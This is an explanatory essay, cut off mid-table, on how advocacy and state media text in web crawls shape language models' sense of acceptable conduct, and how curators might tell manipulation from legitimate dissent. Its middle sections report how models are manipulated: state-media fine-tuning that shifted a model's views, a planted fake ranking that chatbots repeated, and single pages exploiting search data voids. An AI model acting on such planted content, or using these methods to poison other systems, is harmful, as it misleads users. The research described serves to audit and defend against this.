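# Advocacy text in AI training data and its effect on what language models treat as acceptable

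## How web text becomes a model's sense of what is acceptable

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, most of it from the public web. Besides grammar and facts, that writing contains many opinions about conduct, such as what employers may do to staff, what people may do to animals, and how a government may treat its critics. A model that gives advice has learned from those opinions too.

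Some web text is "motivated advocacy", which here means text that people or organizations write to change a norm when they stand to gain from the change, whether or not their claims are true. A norm is a shared standard of what is acceptable, required or forbidden. Trade associations, campaigning charities, governments and political parties all produce such text, some of it to tighten norms and some to loosen them. Loosening a norm isn't inherently wrong, since many reforms that nearly everyone now accepts began with people who stood to gain from them. Model developers therefore have to ask whether motivated advocacy shifts what their models treat as acceptable, and whether they can do anything about it without silencing people who merely disagree with the majority. The best direct evidence concerns animal-welfare editors, state media and political text. There is far less research on groups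 that want to loosen a norm.

### Predicting the next word

Before training, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of that probability.

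A small calculation shows what this does to a contested matter. Suppose the words "Recording staff screens in secret is" continue with "fine" in a share $q$ of the training text and with "wrong" in the rest. If the model gives "fine" the probability $p$, its average penalty is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. The best predictor writes "fine" exactly as often as the training text does. Nobody's judgement about which ending is right enters the sum.

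In real text, openings rarely repeat word for word, and the words before them often show what kind of writer produced them. A model therefore also learns that the sentence ends differently in a software vendor's brochure than in a union newsletter. The overall share of each ending matters most when the context doesn't indicate the kind of writer, as when a user asks a question without giving any background.

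### From web page to model

Commercial developers say little about how they prepare their data. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) complained in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* that this knowledge is concentrated in a few organisations, many of which do not share it. The fullest public account is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, which released a family of models with their data, code and document counts. The numbers apply to one way of preparing data, but the steps are common.

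The process begins with a crawl, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. Most developers rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has scanned the public web since 2008. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the archive holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion each month. Software then extracts the main text and removes menus, advertisements, headers and footers. The name of the organisation behind a page may appear only in those parts, in which case the extracted text keeps the argument but not the name.

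Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Simple rules removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English. That left 38.8 billion. None of these rules concerns who wrote a page or why.

The next step was to remove duplicates. Removing exact copies cut the pool to 12.8 billion documents, removing near-copies cut it to 9.8 billion, and removing long passages that recurred inside otherwise different pages left 9.7 billion. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes another English corpus, reports a similar drop, from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion after exact copies were removed. This step matters a good deal for advocacy because a press release that five hundred sites reprint verbatim is reduced to about one copy, while five hundred supporters who each write their own version still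 count five hundred times.

A classifier, a small program that sorts text by its resemblance to examples, then scored the remaining text for quality. For Olmo 3, the good examples were mostly question-and-answer text and chatbot conversations, and the bad ones came from ordinary web pages. A polished explainer from a well-funded campaign probably scores well and an angry forum comment badly, but this is an inference from the classifier's examples, and the team did not measure it.

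Scores help determine how much weight each document gets in training. Albalak and colleagues describe a general procedure that assigns each document a whole number. Zero removes the document, one keeps it, and anything higher repeats it. The Olmo 3 recipe allowed up to seven repeats for the best-scoring text and discarded much of the worst. It also gave science and software a far larger share than they have on the open web, because small trial models trained on such mixtures did better on tests. These choices change how much of the training text is about politics or farming, but they do not by themselves change which side wrote most of the text within those topics.

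The final mixture contained about 5.9 trillion tokens, with 76.1% from web pages and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Only about one in eighty of the original crawled documents contributed any text.

A page captured by a web crawl may never reach a model's training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched for the output of Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. It found 36 of the maze's pages in two Common Crawl scans, but only one in FineWeb, a public training corpus built from those scans. That fits the 3.0% survival rate it measured after rebuilding FineWeb's filters. Well-written advocacy should survive filtering more often than machine-generated filler, but how much more often would need to be measured.

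The surviving text is the pretraining corpus, from which a model first learns to predict words. Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue any kind of text, whether a sermon, a sales pitch or a court judgment. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using sample answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems with checkable solutions. For the largest Olmo 3 model, the stages that produced the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. Post-training is also when developers deliberately set a model's manners and values. It may strengthen, hide or undo what the model learned in pretraining, so a result about a base model may not hold for a chatbot.

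### Fact, stance, norm and disposition

"The model picked up the advocates' view" can mean very different things. In an invented example, vendors of monitoring software publish hundreds of articles in favour of secretly recording employees' screens, and a model trains on those articles.

After training, the model can explain that monitoring software exists and how often it takes a screenshot. These are facts, and learning them is harmless and often useful. When asked whether an employer may record staff in secret, the model now also answers yes and gives reasons. This answer expresses a stance, which is the side a text or model takes on a stated question and can be measured as support or opposition. When a manager who has never mentioned monitoring asks for help with a remote team that keeps missing deadlines, the model suggests a shared calendar, a weekly call and a hidden screen recorder,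 all in the same even tone. If it does this sort of thing across many prompts, it has a disposition, which is a stable tendency to answer or act in a certain way.

The norm in this example is people's shared expectation that an employer tells staff before recording them. A model can report that norm correctly ("most employees would object") and still give advice that ignores it. "A model's norms" is shorthand for how the model tends to handle questions of what is acceptable, which is the sense that matters to its users.

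An opinion survey measures a model's stances, but the manager with the late team never asks for an opinion, and so gets no argument to weigh and no sign that the question is contested. A model could therefore do well on the survey and still serve the manager badly, or the reverse. Learning a fact from advocacy also doesn't show that a model has adopted the advocate's view, just as it wouldn't for a human reader.

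### Shares of text and shares of people

A survey of public opinion counts each person once. Training counts tokens, and people differ enormously in how many they write.

Here is another invented case. In a town of 1,000 people, ten hold an unusual view on some practice and 990 hold the usual one. Between them they write 1,000 pages on the subject, all of the same length, and the ten write 300. So 1% of the people have produced 30% of the text. Each of the ten has written 30 pages, against an average of about 0.7 for everyone else, a ratio of roughly 42 to 1. In general, if a group makes up a share $p$ of the population and its members write $r$ times as much as other people, its share of the text is

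$$s=\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)}.$$

A ratio of 42 is less extreme than it sounds, because most of the 990 have written nothing. People seldom write essays defending something that nobody around them disputes.

Preparing the corpus then changes the group's share of the pages again, even though nobody in the town has changed their mind. Suppose half of the group's 300 pages are copies of the other half. Removing duplicates leaves the group with 150 pages against everyone else's 700, or 18% of the total. If those 150 are careful essays that earn a high quality score and appear three times each, while everyone else's pages appear once, the group's share rises to 39%.

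On real platforms, too, a small share of users writes much of the text. Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, counted 260 million comments by 6.2 million users on Naver News, South Korea's largest news platform. The most active tenth of commenters wrote half of all comments, and the less active half wrote 15%. Commenting was most unequal on politics, and inequality rose sharply around presidential elections. In figures from Gibson (2019), cited in *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), the top 1% of commenters wrote 34.5% of the comments, which is close to the share in the invented town. According to *The Tip of the Iceberg* (2025), by Lisa Oswald and colleagues, the pattern holds for political content across platforms, periods and cultures.

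These studies count posts on particular sites, not text in a training corpus, so they can overstate what heavy users contribute to a corpus once duplicates are removed. Pew Research Center found in *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* that in the summer of 2021 the most active quarter of American adult users produced 97% of tweets, but only 14% of that group's posts were original. About half were retweets, and removing duplicates would remove most of those.

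The argument also depends on showing that heavy writers' views differ from other people's, because otherwise their extra output would not change the balance of opinion. Commenters are mostly private individuals, so applying findings about them to an industry body or a campaign is an extrapolation. It seems reasonable, since an organisation that pays people to write should produce more than an unpaid enthusiast, but participation research does not establish it.

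A view can be overrepresented in web text because the law suppresses the alternatives, even if its supporters aren't zealous. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) points out that Russian-language web text on some topics leans towards the state's view for this reason. Training on such text can change a model's views, at least when a government produces the text. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues made an open model more favourable to China's leaders and institutions by training it further on Chinese state-coordinated media.

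### Training and live search

Many chatbots can also search the web while composing an answer. The program sends a query, retrieves a few pages and uses them to write its reply, leaving the model's weights unchanged. A chatbot can produce the same sentence from search results or from training text, and public discussion often confuses the two.

Some coverage attributes to training data what seems to come from search. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) is about the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. But it quotes NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, referring to "the retrieved data of artificial intelligence chatbots", which suggests search. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Thomas Germain describes posting a made-up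 ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters on his own website to see whether chatbots would repeat it. They did, within about 24 hours. The security writer Bruce Schneier titled his post on the episode *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but training could hardly have worked so fast. Olmo 3, for example, came out late in 2025, and its web text stops at the end of 2024.

Very little text can mislead a chatbot that searches the web. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) chose topics with almost no reliable web coverage, published a single page on each, and found their content in 31% of the chatbot answers. Share of text hardly matters here, because a chatbot can draw on one page when there are no competing ones.

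Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tried to determine whether the Pravda network's content reaches chatbots' answers through training or through search. They put 13 prompts based on Kremlin claims to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, nearly always in reply to a narrow question that mainstream outlets had not covered. The team concluded that gaps in search results explain the citations better than corrupted training does. This is persuasive for the citations but weaker as evidence about training in general, because a link shows what a search found, and text absorbed in training leaves no link. The sample was also small, as the team acknowledges, and the prompts tested false claims of fact, not whether a model had become more accepting of some practice.

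Site owners can already treat search and training separately. OpenAI lets a website allow its search crawler and block its training crawler, or the reverse, though if the site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. A search provider can remove a bad page from its results so that later answers don't use it, but deleting a page from the web doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. To change them, the developer has to retrain the model on a different corpus or train the existing model further.

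## Telling motivated advocacy from legitimate dissent

When a developer retrains a model on a different corpus, a curator has to choose the text, and must first decide which documents are a problem.

A text is motivated advocacy if its writers have a stake in changing a norm. It is legitimate dissent if its writers argue openly against a prevailing norm and respond to evidence, regardless of who gains. A text can be both, such as a signed report against solitary confinement that former prisoners publish with data anyone can check. Curators therefore can't treat the two as separate categories when sorting documents. The worrying documents are those that are motivated advocacy but not legitimate dissent.

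The definition of motivated advocacy also excludes anything people write to defend a norm they profit from, because they aren't trying to change it. A curator who removed only motivated advocacy would therefore tilt the training data towards the existing norm in every dispute, so a fair test has to cover the norm's defenders as well.

### Should interested text count for less?

The argument for discounting it has four steps:

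1. The writers gain if the norm changes.
2. What they stand to gain biases what they write.
3. Biased text misleads whoever learns from it.
4. So a model should learn less from it than from other text.

A writer's interests are often hard to establish. *The science of spin* points out that campaigns to make settled evidence look unsettled, usually called *manufactured doubt*, let the interested parties stay hidden. Where interests are visible, they are found on all sides of a debate. A rule against interested writers would exclude both Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccine safety who had investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the UN's climate panel and had investments in alternative energy. The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann give these two examples in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), and Katherine Furman's review of the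 book repeats them.

For the second step, the best evidence comes from medicine, where most trials declare their funding. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical studies, reported in 2012 that industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely as others to reach a positive result, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that Cochrane's 2017 update, which drew on 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, found much the same. The link doesn't appear everywhere, and six of 11 studies in surgery did not find it.

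Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may pay for trials of the drugs they have most reason to believe in. Such choices could also help explain why results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding, as reported in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*.

This kind of bias can be invisible in a single document. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* examined reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews that sweetener companies sponsored favoured the product, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsors. Yet a standard assessment of methods rated three of the four sponsored reviews and 20 of the 23 others as having a high risk of bias, so it would not have picked out the sponsored ones. Four reviews is a very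 small sample, but Cochrane's 2012 review also found no difference in risk of bias between industry-funded trials and others.

The choice of what to study can mislead readers even when the results are true. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, describe research on bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles human oestrogen. Among studies of low doses, 90% of the government-funded ones found a link with harm and none of the industry-funded ones did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen, so even an honest report of the rats' health could give readers the wrong idea. True statements on a web page can have the same effect. *Small edits, large models* (2026) describes animal-welfare editors who add facts to Wikipedia, within its rules, to make the subject more prominent.

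These studies examined scientific results, so applying them to essays about norms is an extrapolation. The bias may well be larger in essays, which go through fewer checks than drug trials, but nobody in this literature measured it.

The third step runs into the familiar objection that an author's interest doesn't make a claim false. A little probability makes the objection exact. When someone asserts a claim, a careful reader should update by

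$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{asserts it}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{asserts it}\mid\text{false})}.$$

Suppose a vendor would call its product harmless 95% of the time if it were harmless and 90% of the time if it weren't. A reader who starts at even odds should be 51% confident that the product is harmless after hearing the vendor's claim. If an independent laboratory would make the same claim 90% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, the reader should be 82% confident after hearing it from the laboratory. The vendor's claim is very weak evidence that the product is harmless, but it isn't evidence of harm. This reasoning applies only to the vendor's word, since readers can check any data or arguments it publishes for themselves.

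A language model can learn something like the discount readers apply to claims from interested parties, but only if the text shows who is speaking. When a vendor pays for an article that appears to come from an independent expert, the text misleads the model about the source of the claim. This suggests that hiding an interest does more damage than having one, though that is an inference from how training works, and experiments would have to confirm it.

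The fourth step goes wrong for people whom a norm harms, who have the largest stake in changing it and often know the most about its effects. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2015) argues that social power biases moral principles, and that arguments such as the Golden Rule did little to shift people whose position depended on slavery. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with forms of free labour after abolition, and how freed people's struggle over its terms shaped what others understood free labour to mean. Anderson argues that people are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected takes part.

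A curator in 1840 who followed the four steps would have marked down the memoirs of people who had escaped slavery, since they stood to gain from abolition. Marking down the slaveholders as well would have been more even-handed, but it would have left little writing from anyone who had lived on a plantation. The argument therefore supports only a narrower rule, that interested writers shouldn't gain extra influence over a model by hiding who they are or by making one voice look like many. A writer's interest alone is a reason to check their claims, but a poor reason to remove them.

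### Philosophers on harmful dissent

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for letting dissenters speak in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion* (1859), the second chapter of *On Liberty*. He argued that a silenced opinion may be true, and that even a false one may contain part of the truth. Even when the accepted view is wholly true, people who never hear it challenged hold it as a prejudice and in time forget what it means. Mill also wanted people to hear arguments from those who believe them and "do their very utmost for them", a description that fits campaigners. He thought that if either side of an open question deserved extra encouragement, it was the minority.

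That would lead a curator to keep minority advocacy, and perhaps to favour it. But Mill was writing about silencing, and a model can still learn from a view that makes up 5% of the text on a subject when it could have made up 30%. His argument doesn't settle which share is right. He also expected fierce argument to benefit the calm bystander who listens to both sides and compares them. Training a model to predict the next word doesn't guarantee any such comparison.

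Historians have documented dissent meant to prevent a conclusion. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace how a small network of scientists with ties to industry and politics disputed the evidence on smoking, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. *From nuclear winter to climate change* (Oreskes, 2015) describes one of the network's centres, the George C. Marshall Institute, which three physicists founded in 1984 to defend Ronald Reagan's missile-defence plan. Most American scientists and engineers opposed the plan. The physicists replied that there was no consensus, only a debate, and that the media therefore owed them equal time. They later used the same approach against climate science.

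Biddle and Leuschner try to identify exactly what is wrong with such dissent. They begin with the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the UN climate panel's fourth report. The institute wanted a particular answer, but that alone is not the problem, because scientists working within an established theory usually expect a particular answer too, and that helps them. A political or economic stake is not enough either, because the desire for money or fame can usefully push researchers into neglected lines of work, provided they also care about the truth. Biddle and Leuschner find it plausible that dissent does harm when money or politics is the only motive, but they set that test aside because outsiders can rarely prove there is no other motive, and because some climate sceptics are sincere.

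Their own account relies on inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a hypothesis. Dissent from a hypothesis harms the growth of knowledge, they argue, if all of these hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research breaks established standards.
3. It guards against costs to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
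4. Those costs and risks fall largely on different people.

The bisphenol A studies illustrate the last three. Choosing an insensitive rat lowered the manufacturers' risk from a false alarm but raised everyone else's risk from a missed danger. It also broke a rule of toxicology that the test animal must respond to the kind of substance under study. Knowledge suffers afterward because scientists have to answer the same bad objections repeatedly, sometimes before politicians, and others learn to avoid the subject. Disputing Einstein's account of simultaneity with equally poor methods would be bad science too, but it would hardly slow other scientists down, because no powerful group has money at stake.

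De Melo-Martín and Intemann reply that these conditions miss obvious cases. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or that childhood vaccines are safe, work against drug companies' interests. The standards condition is also hard to apply, because the two sides may disagree about whether anyone broke a standard, as when one group discards as noise what the other regards as the signal. Furman reports that the book examines several ways of identifying bad dissent, including financial stakes, bad faith and lack of credentials, and finds that each would also exclude useful disagreement. *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* calls the targeting of dissent "both misguided and dangerous". De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather build public trust in science, so that bad dissent does less damage.

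Miller (2021), in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, tries to repair Biddle and Leuschner's account. They offered only sufficient conditions, so a missed case doesn't refute them, but Miller agrees that missing so many makes the account less useful. Miller's version counts dissent as inappropriate if it meets any of three conditions: it came from a politically illegitimate process, it would distribute the risks of error unjustly, or it uses a standard of evidence outside the workable range. In an example of the third condition, nearly all the ladybirds that ate a genetically modified maize were dead after eight days. The researcher ran a second experiment, stopped recording after seven days, and declared the maize safe.

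All these accounts concern factual hypotheses and apply only partly to norms. Toxicologists have agreed rules for choosing test rats, but no comparable rules exist for assessing the claim that adults may do as they like in private. Miller's condition about unjust risks is even harder to apply to norms. Disputes over norms are often about who should bear which risks, so a curator would have to settle the dispute before deciding who could take part in it.

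Another of Miller's ideas applies better here. When the two sides disagree about the risks themselves, Miller would rely on a consensus if knowledge is the best explanation for it. One sign of this is that the people who share the consensus are socially diverse. A moral consensus that formed while the people most affected could not safely speak lacks this sign, so a curator has less reason to protect it.

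De Melo-Martín and Intemann are probably right that no criterion separates good dissent from bad without mistakes. This is a strong argument against silencing people, but a weaker one for leaving a corpus alone. Ordinary data preparation already changes each side's share of the text, so the curator is choosing between kinds of error.

### Who wrote it, how it spread, what it says

A curator can examine the author and funding of a document, the way it spread, or its content.

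Checking authors is easy with a list of websites or funders, but it misses a great deal. *SWARM* (2026) collected 2,183 search results in nine languages, and trained coders marked which ones supported Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist of known propaganda outlets missed most of the supporting documents, because mainstream sites carried such material too. Checking authors is also even-handed only if the list includes those who profit from the existing norm, and suspicion tends to fall on dissenters. Siegel had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, he recounts that after he criticised anti-smoking groups for overstating the dangers of secondhand smoke, other campaigners accused him of taking tobacco money, and he was expelled from a discussion list.

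The way a text spread can reveal hidden sponsorship, coordination, mass copying or fabrication, such as invented people and evidence. A curator can look for all of these without deciding which side is right. Meta once defined coordinated inauthentic behaviour by conduct, as people or pages working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, report that the company later narrowed its attention to "adversarial threat actors". That change made the rule depend partly on who was acting.

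Coordination and concealment can both be legitimate. Unions and churches coordinate, and marchers carry identical signs. A writer who uses a pen name to avoid prison is still one person expressing one opinion. But a company that pays twenty apparently independent bloggers to promote its view misleads readers about how much support the view has and where that support comes from.

Even this approach won't affect both sides equally, because defenders of a norm often have schools, official statements and established newspapers, and don't need a covert campaign. A government can also ban opposing arguments, which is why *TildeOpen LLM* filtered Russian-language text by topic as well as by website. A curator who looks only for covert campaigns will therefore find more of them among challengers, even if the defenders' arguments are no better.

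Examining a text's content comes closest to examining what a model will learn from it. Oreskes writes that reopening a debate is always legitimate when there are new data, but describes a campaign to discredit the American ban on the pesticide DDT that relied on a false claim. The campaigners said the ban had killed millions of people by depriving poor countries of a means of controlling malaria. In fact, the ban applied only in the United States, and other countries remained free to use DDT. A curator can check that claim without taking a position on pesticides.

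Other judgements about content are less reliable. *On allegations of invasive species denialism* warns that scholars from different disciplines can mistake criticism for denial, and that false accusations reduce trust in science. The smaller language models in *SWARM* made a similar mistake, often labelling a document as supporting propaganda merely because it discussed the same subject. The best model scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 means finding every supporting document with no false alarms.

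Curators are also most likely to favour the prevailing view without noticing when they judge content. Mill observed that people condemn sarcasm and invective aimed at accepted opinions, but call it righteous indignation when the target is an unpopular one. He added that even the worst offences in argument, such as suppressing facts or misrepresenting opponents, are constantly committed in good faith. A false claim that supports the norm can pass for common sense and go unchecked. The overstatements Siegel objected to came from the side with the better case on smoking.

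Given these weaknesses, a curator can reasonably use authorship to decide which texts to examine, and then act on a text if it spread through deception or if its argument depends on false claims.

### Hard cases

All three checks give the same result for tobacco-funded doubt. In a 1969 memo quoted in Pomona College Magazine (2019), a tobacco executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." The companies profited, funded research and advocacy through others, and made scientific claims that failed. Miller finds that the episode meets all four of Biddle and Leuschner's conditions. But the verdict applies to those documents, not to everyone who opposed a smoking ban. A smoker who writes to a newspaper to defend smoking in bars has a stake but no hidden sponsor, and may accept every medical fact.

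Early campaigns to decriminalise homosexuality show how badly screening documents for their authors' personal interest can go wrong. Karl Heinrich Ulrichs, a German lawyer who was attracted to men, began publishing pamphlets about such attraction in 1864 under the name Numa Numantius. In 1867 he spoke for reform at a congress of German jurists in Munich, who shouted him down, and he soon began to publish under his own name. He also held that men like him had a woman's soul in a man's body, a theory that a strict fact-checker would reject today. A curator who removed documents because of the author's personal interest, a pen name or a false theory would have removed one of the founding arguments for a reform that much of the world now accepts. Ulrichs's pen name misled nobody about how many people agreed with him, and the case against imprisoning people didn't depend on his theory.

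Drug-law reformers are harder to treat as a group. Campaigns to relax cannabis laws have included patients, people with convictions, retired police officers and companies that hoped to sell the drug. A company that publishes a signed report with its data is dissenting legitimately, however much it expects to earn. If it secretly funds a patients' group, the group's articles fail the openness requirement even when every statement is true. The patients' own accounts may still be worth keeping in the training data, ideally with the sponsor's name attached.

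The two sides of the file-sharing debate have similar stakes in it. People who share music get it free, and the owners of some file-sharing sites earn money from advertising. Record companies earn more if people believe that copying is wrong. Both sides have promoted estimates of how much copying reduces sales. A curator who distrusts one side's estimates because of who paid for them has to distrust the other's too, so comparing their methods is more useful. The estimates can't settle whether copying a song is a kind of theft, because that is a question about the norm.

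Forums that promote eating disorders pose a different problem. Their members present anorexia as a way of life and exchange advice on eating less and hiding it from relatives. Most seem sincere, no sponsor pays them, and they gain little apart from company. Checks on authorship and spread find nothing suspicious. A curator may well exclude the advice because it can injure someone who follows it, but that is a safety rule. Calling the posts motivated advocacy would stretch the term to cover anything the curator considered harmful. A safety rule can also remove only the instructions and keep members' accounts of their illness, which may help a model recognise a user in trouble.

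The newest case involves real supporters who post text that AI has written for them. In what Kunst and colleagues call "cyborg propaganda", an organiser issues one instruction, a program writes a different version for each supporter in that person's own style, and the supporters publish the results from their own accounts. A platform called LogiVote already writes unique comments for users to post, and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. The supporters may believe every word, but readers can't see that thousands of apparently independent opinions came from one organiser.

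Kunst and colleagues take seriously the defence that such tools could help people who have a view but struggle to express it, or local activists whom paid advertising would otherwise drown out. They set four conditions for accepting it: poorly funded groups have access on equal terms, participants can see who is behind an instruction and who pays for it, participants can change the text substantially, and the organiser is identifiable and accountable. They conclude that the commercial systems fail all four.

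The main danger of a campaign to a training corpus is its volume, because removing duplicates leaves most rewritten posts in place. The fairest response is probably to keep the argument but count the whole campaign as a few documents. This requires evidence that the posts were centrally directed, because someone who uses AI to tidy up their own opinion isn't running a campaign, but may produce a post that looks exactly like one from a campaign.

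### A checklist for a second curator

A second person should be able to apply these steps to a document without knowing what the first one decided.

1. Write down the norm in question and whether the document attacks it, defends it or only reports on it. If it only reports, keep it.
2. Note who gains if readers agree and who gains if they don't. Use this to decide how closely to look, never as the reason for removal.
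3. Look for a hidden sponsor, one source posing as many, mass copying, or invented people or evidence. A pen name alone doesn't count.
4. Check the factual claims that the argument depends on, and whether the authors corrected any errors that others pointed out. Don't mark moral claims true or false.
5. Ask whether the writer is someone the norm harms, and how many other first-hand accounts the corpus contains. If there are few, require stronger evidence before removing this one.
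6. If the real concern is that a reader could get hurt, apply a safety rule and record it as one.
7. Imagine the same document, with the same funding, methods and quality of evidence, arguing for the other side. If the decision would change, it was based on the opinion, so start again.
8. If steps 3, 4 and 6 turned up nothing, keep the document. Otherwise, write down the specific fault and the evidence for it.

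## Measuring how much advocacy text a corpus holds

A pretraining corpus may hold billions of documents, too many for a person to check one by one with a checklist. Before choosing a remedy, a curator needs a corpus audit, a count of the kinds of text in the corpus, usually made by running a classifier on a sample. Researchers have taken three approaches: searching a corpus for copies of known government articles, using language models to label a random sample, and estimating how much of one kind of text gets through data preparation.

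### Matching against known sources

A curator who already has a collection of an interested party's writing can use software to search the corpus for the same passages. Waight and colleagues, who ran the training experiment described earlier, used this method to measure how much Chinese state media a public corpus contains.

They collected 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They compared both sets with the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a training corpus built from Common Crawl.

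The software breaks each document into every run of five consecutive words and counts the runs that two documents share. If no run occurs twice in the same document, the overlap score is

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{runs in both documents}}{\sqrt{\text{runs in the first}\times\text{runs in the second}}}.$$

Scores range from 0 for two documents with no run in common to 1 for identical documents. Waight and colleagues counted scores of 0.2 or higher as matches. A page that contains a copied passage can score this low because web pages often contain other material too. For example, a page with 400 runs that shares 40 of them with a 100-run article scores $40/\sqrt{400\times100}=0.2$.

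Two research assistants tested this cut-off by reading pairs of documents. For pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one thought 85.6% involved copying and the other thought 94.8% did. Both found copying in a larger share of the higher-scoring pairs.

Over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language text. The rate was much higher among documents that named particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the name, while documents about football or the weather stayed close to the overall rate. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to what a model was trained on for the subjects a government cares about most.

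Waight and colleagues note that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents that come from Chinese Wikipedia's website. This comparison overstates the difference because it counts copies of state text on any site but leaves out copies of Wikipedia text on other sites. For a fairer comparison, the team matched 745,640 Wikipedia articles in the same way and found matches in 0.13% of the corpus, which makes the state text about 12 times as common.

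Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, compared with 7.64% of all the Chinese-language documents. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a fiction site. The list of official sites was probably incomplete, so 12.2% may be too low. Even so, blocking the listed sites would leave most of the matching documents in the corpus.

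Chinese officials use standard phrases that other writers pick up, so a match doesn't always mean that someone copied a particular article. Waight and colleagues think the spread of this language explains more of the matches than direct copying does. A page that quotes official slogans at length to criticise them could also match, since the overlap score doesn't measure stance. Most matching documents share only some passages with the state text, so although 1.64% of documents match, the matching passages make up a smaller share of the words.

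Waight and colleagues believe their total is too low, because their collection covers only some of the government's direct interventions in the media and almost none of the indirect ones. When they used a larger collection, with more than seven million articles from the state news agency Xinhua, the match rate rose. The total also leaves out any copies that fall below the cut-off. If one in a hundred of the other 186 million documents were a missed copy, the total would be 60% higher.

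State media is also unusually easy to find by matching text, because a government can make many newspapers print the same words. The texts share very little wording when a trade association pays twenty bloggers to write their own articles, or when a campaign uses software to rewrite one message for each supporter.

### Testing models whose training data is secret

Outsiders can't search the corpus of a commercial model, but they can look for traces of it in the model's output. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text almost word for word, especially those that appeared many times.

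Waight and colleagues selected the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated documents from the rest of CulturaX, and another 1,000 that were typical of the rest. They gave the first ten words of each phrase to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and compared each model's continuation with the real ending. A phrase counted as memorised if the number of single-character changes needed to turn the continuation into the real ending was less than 40% of the length of the longer of the two.

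Between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases passed, depending on the model. These rates were at least as high as those for the ordinary phrases, many of which were stock notices, such as a website's statement that an article reflects only its author's views.

Waight and colleagues estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones, so the results are good evidence that the phrases were in the training data and not just easy to guess. The results don't show how much state text the data contained, because the researchers deliberately chose phrases that occur often, and models memorise only a small part of their training text. It is also unclear from a completed phrase whether the model learned it from a government site or from the fiction site that copied it. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

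### Classifying a sample

A curator who has no collection to match against can draw a random sample of the corpus and have a classifier label each document. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used this method in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* to study political text in the datasets behind three open model families. Olmo 3 was trained on Dolma 3 and then on a smaller, more selective set called Dolmino 3, Falcon 2 on RefinedWeb, and Pythia on the Pile. For Olmo 3, the team also examined two post-training sets, one of sample answers and one of pairs of better and worse answers.

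They drew about 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and up to about 255,000 from each of the others, then removed text that wasn't in English. Two language models labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" covered both balanced political writing and non-political text. If only one model labelled a document as left- or right-leaning, they used that label. If the models gave opposite leans, one model's label took precedence.

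| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
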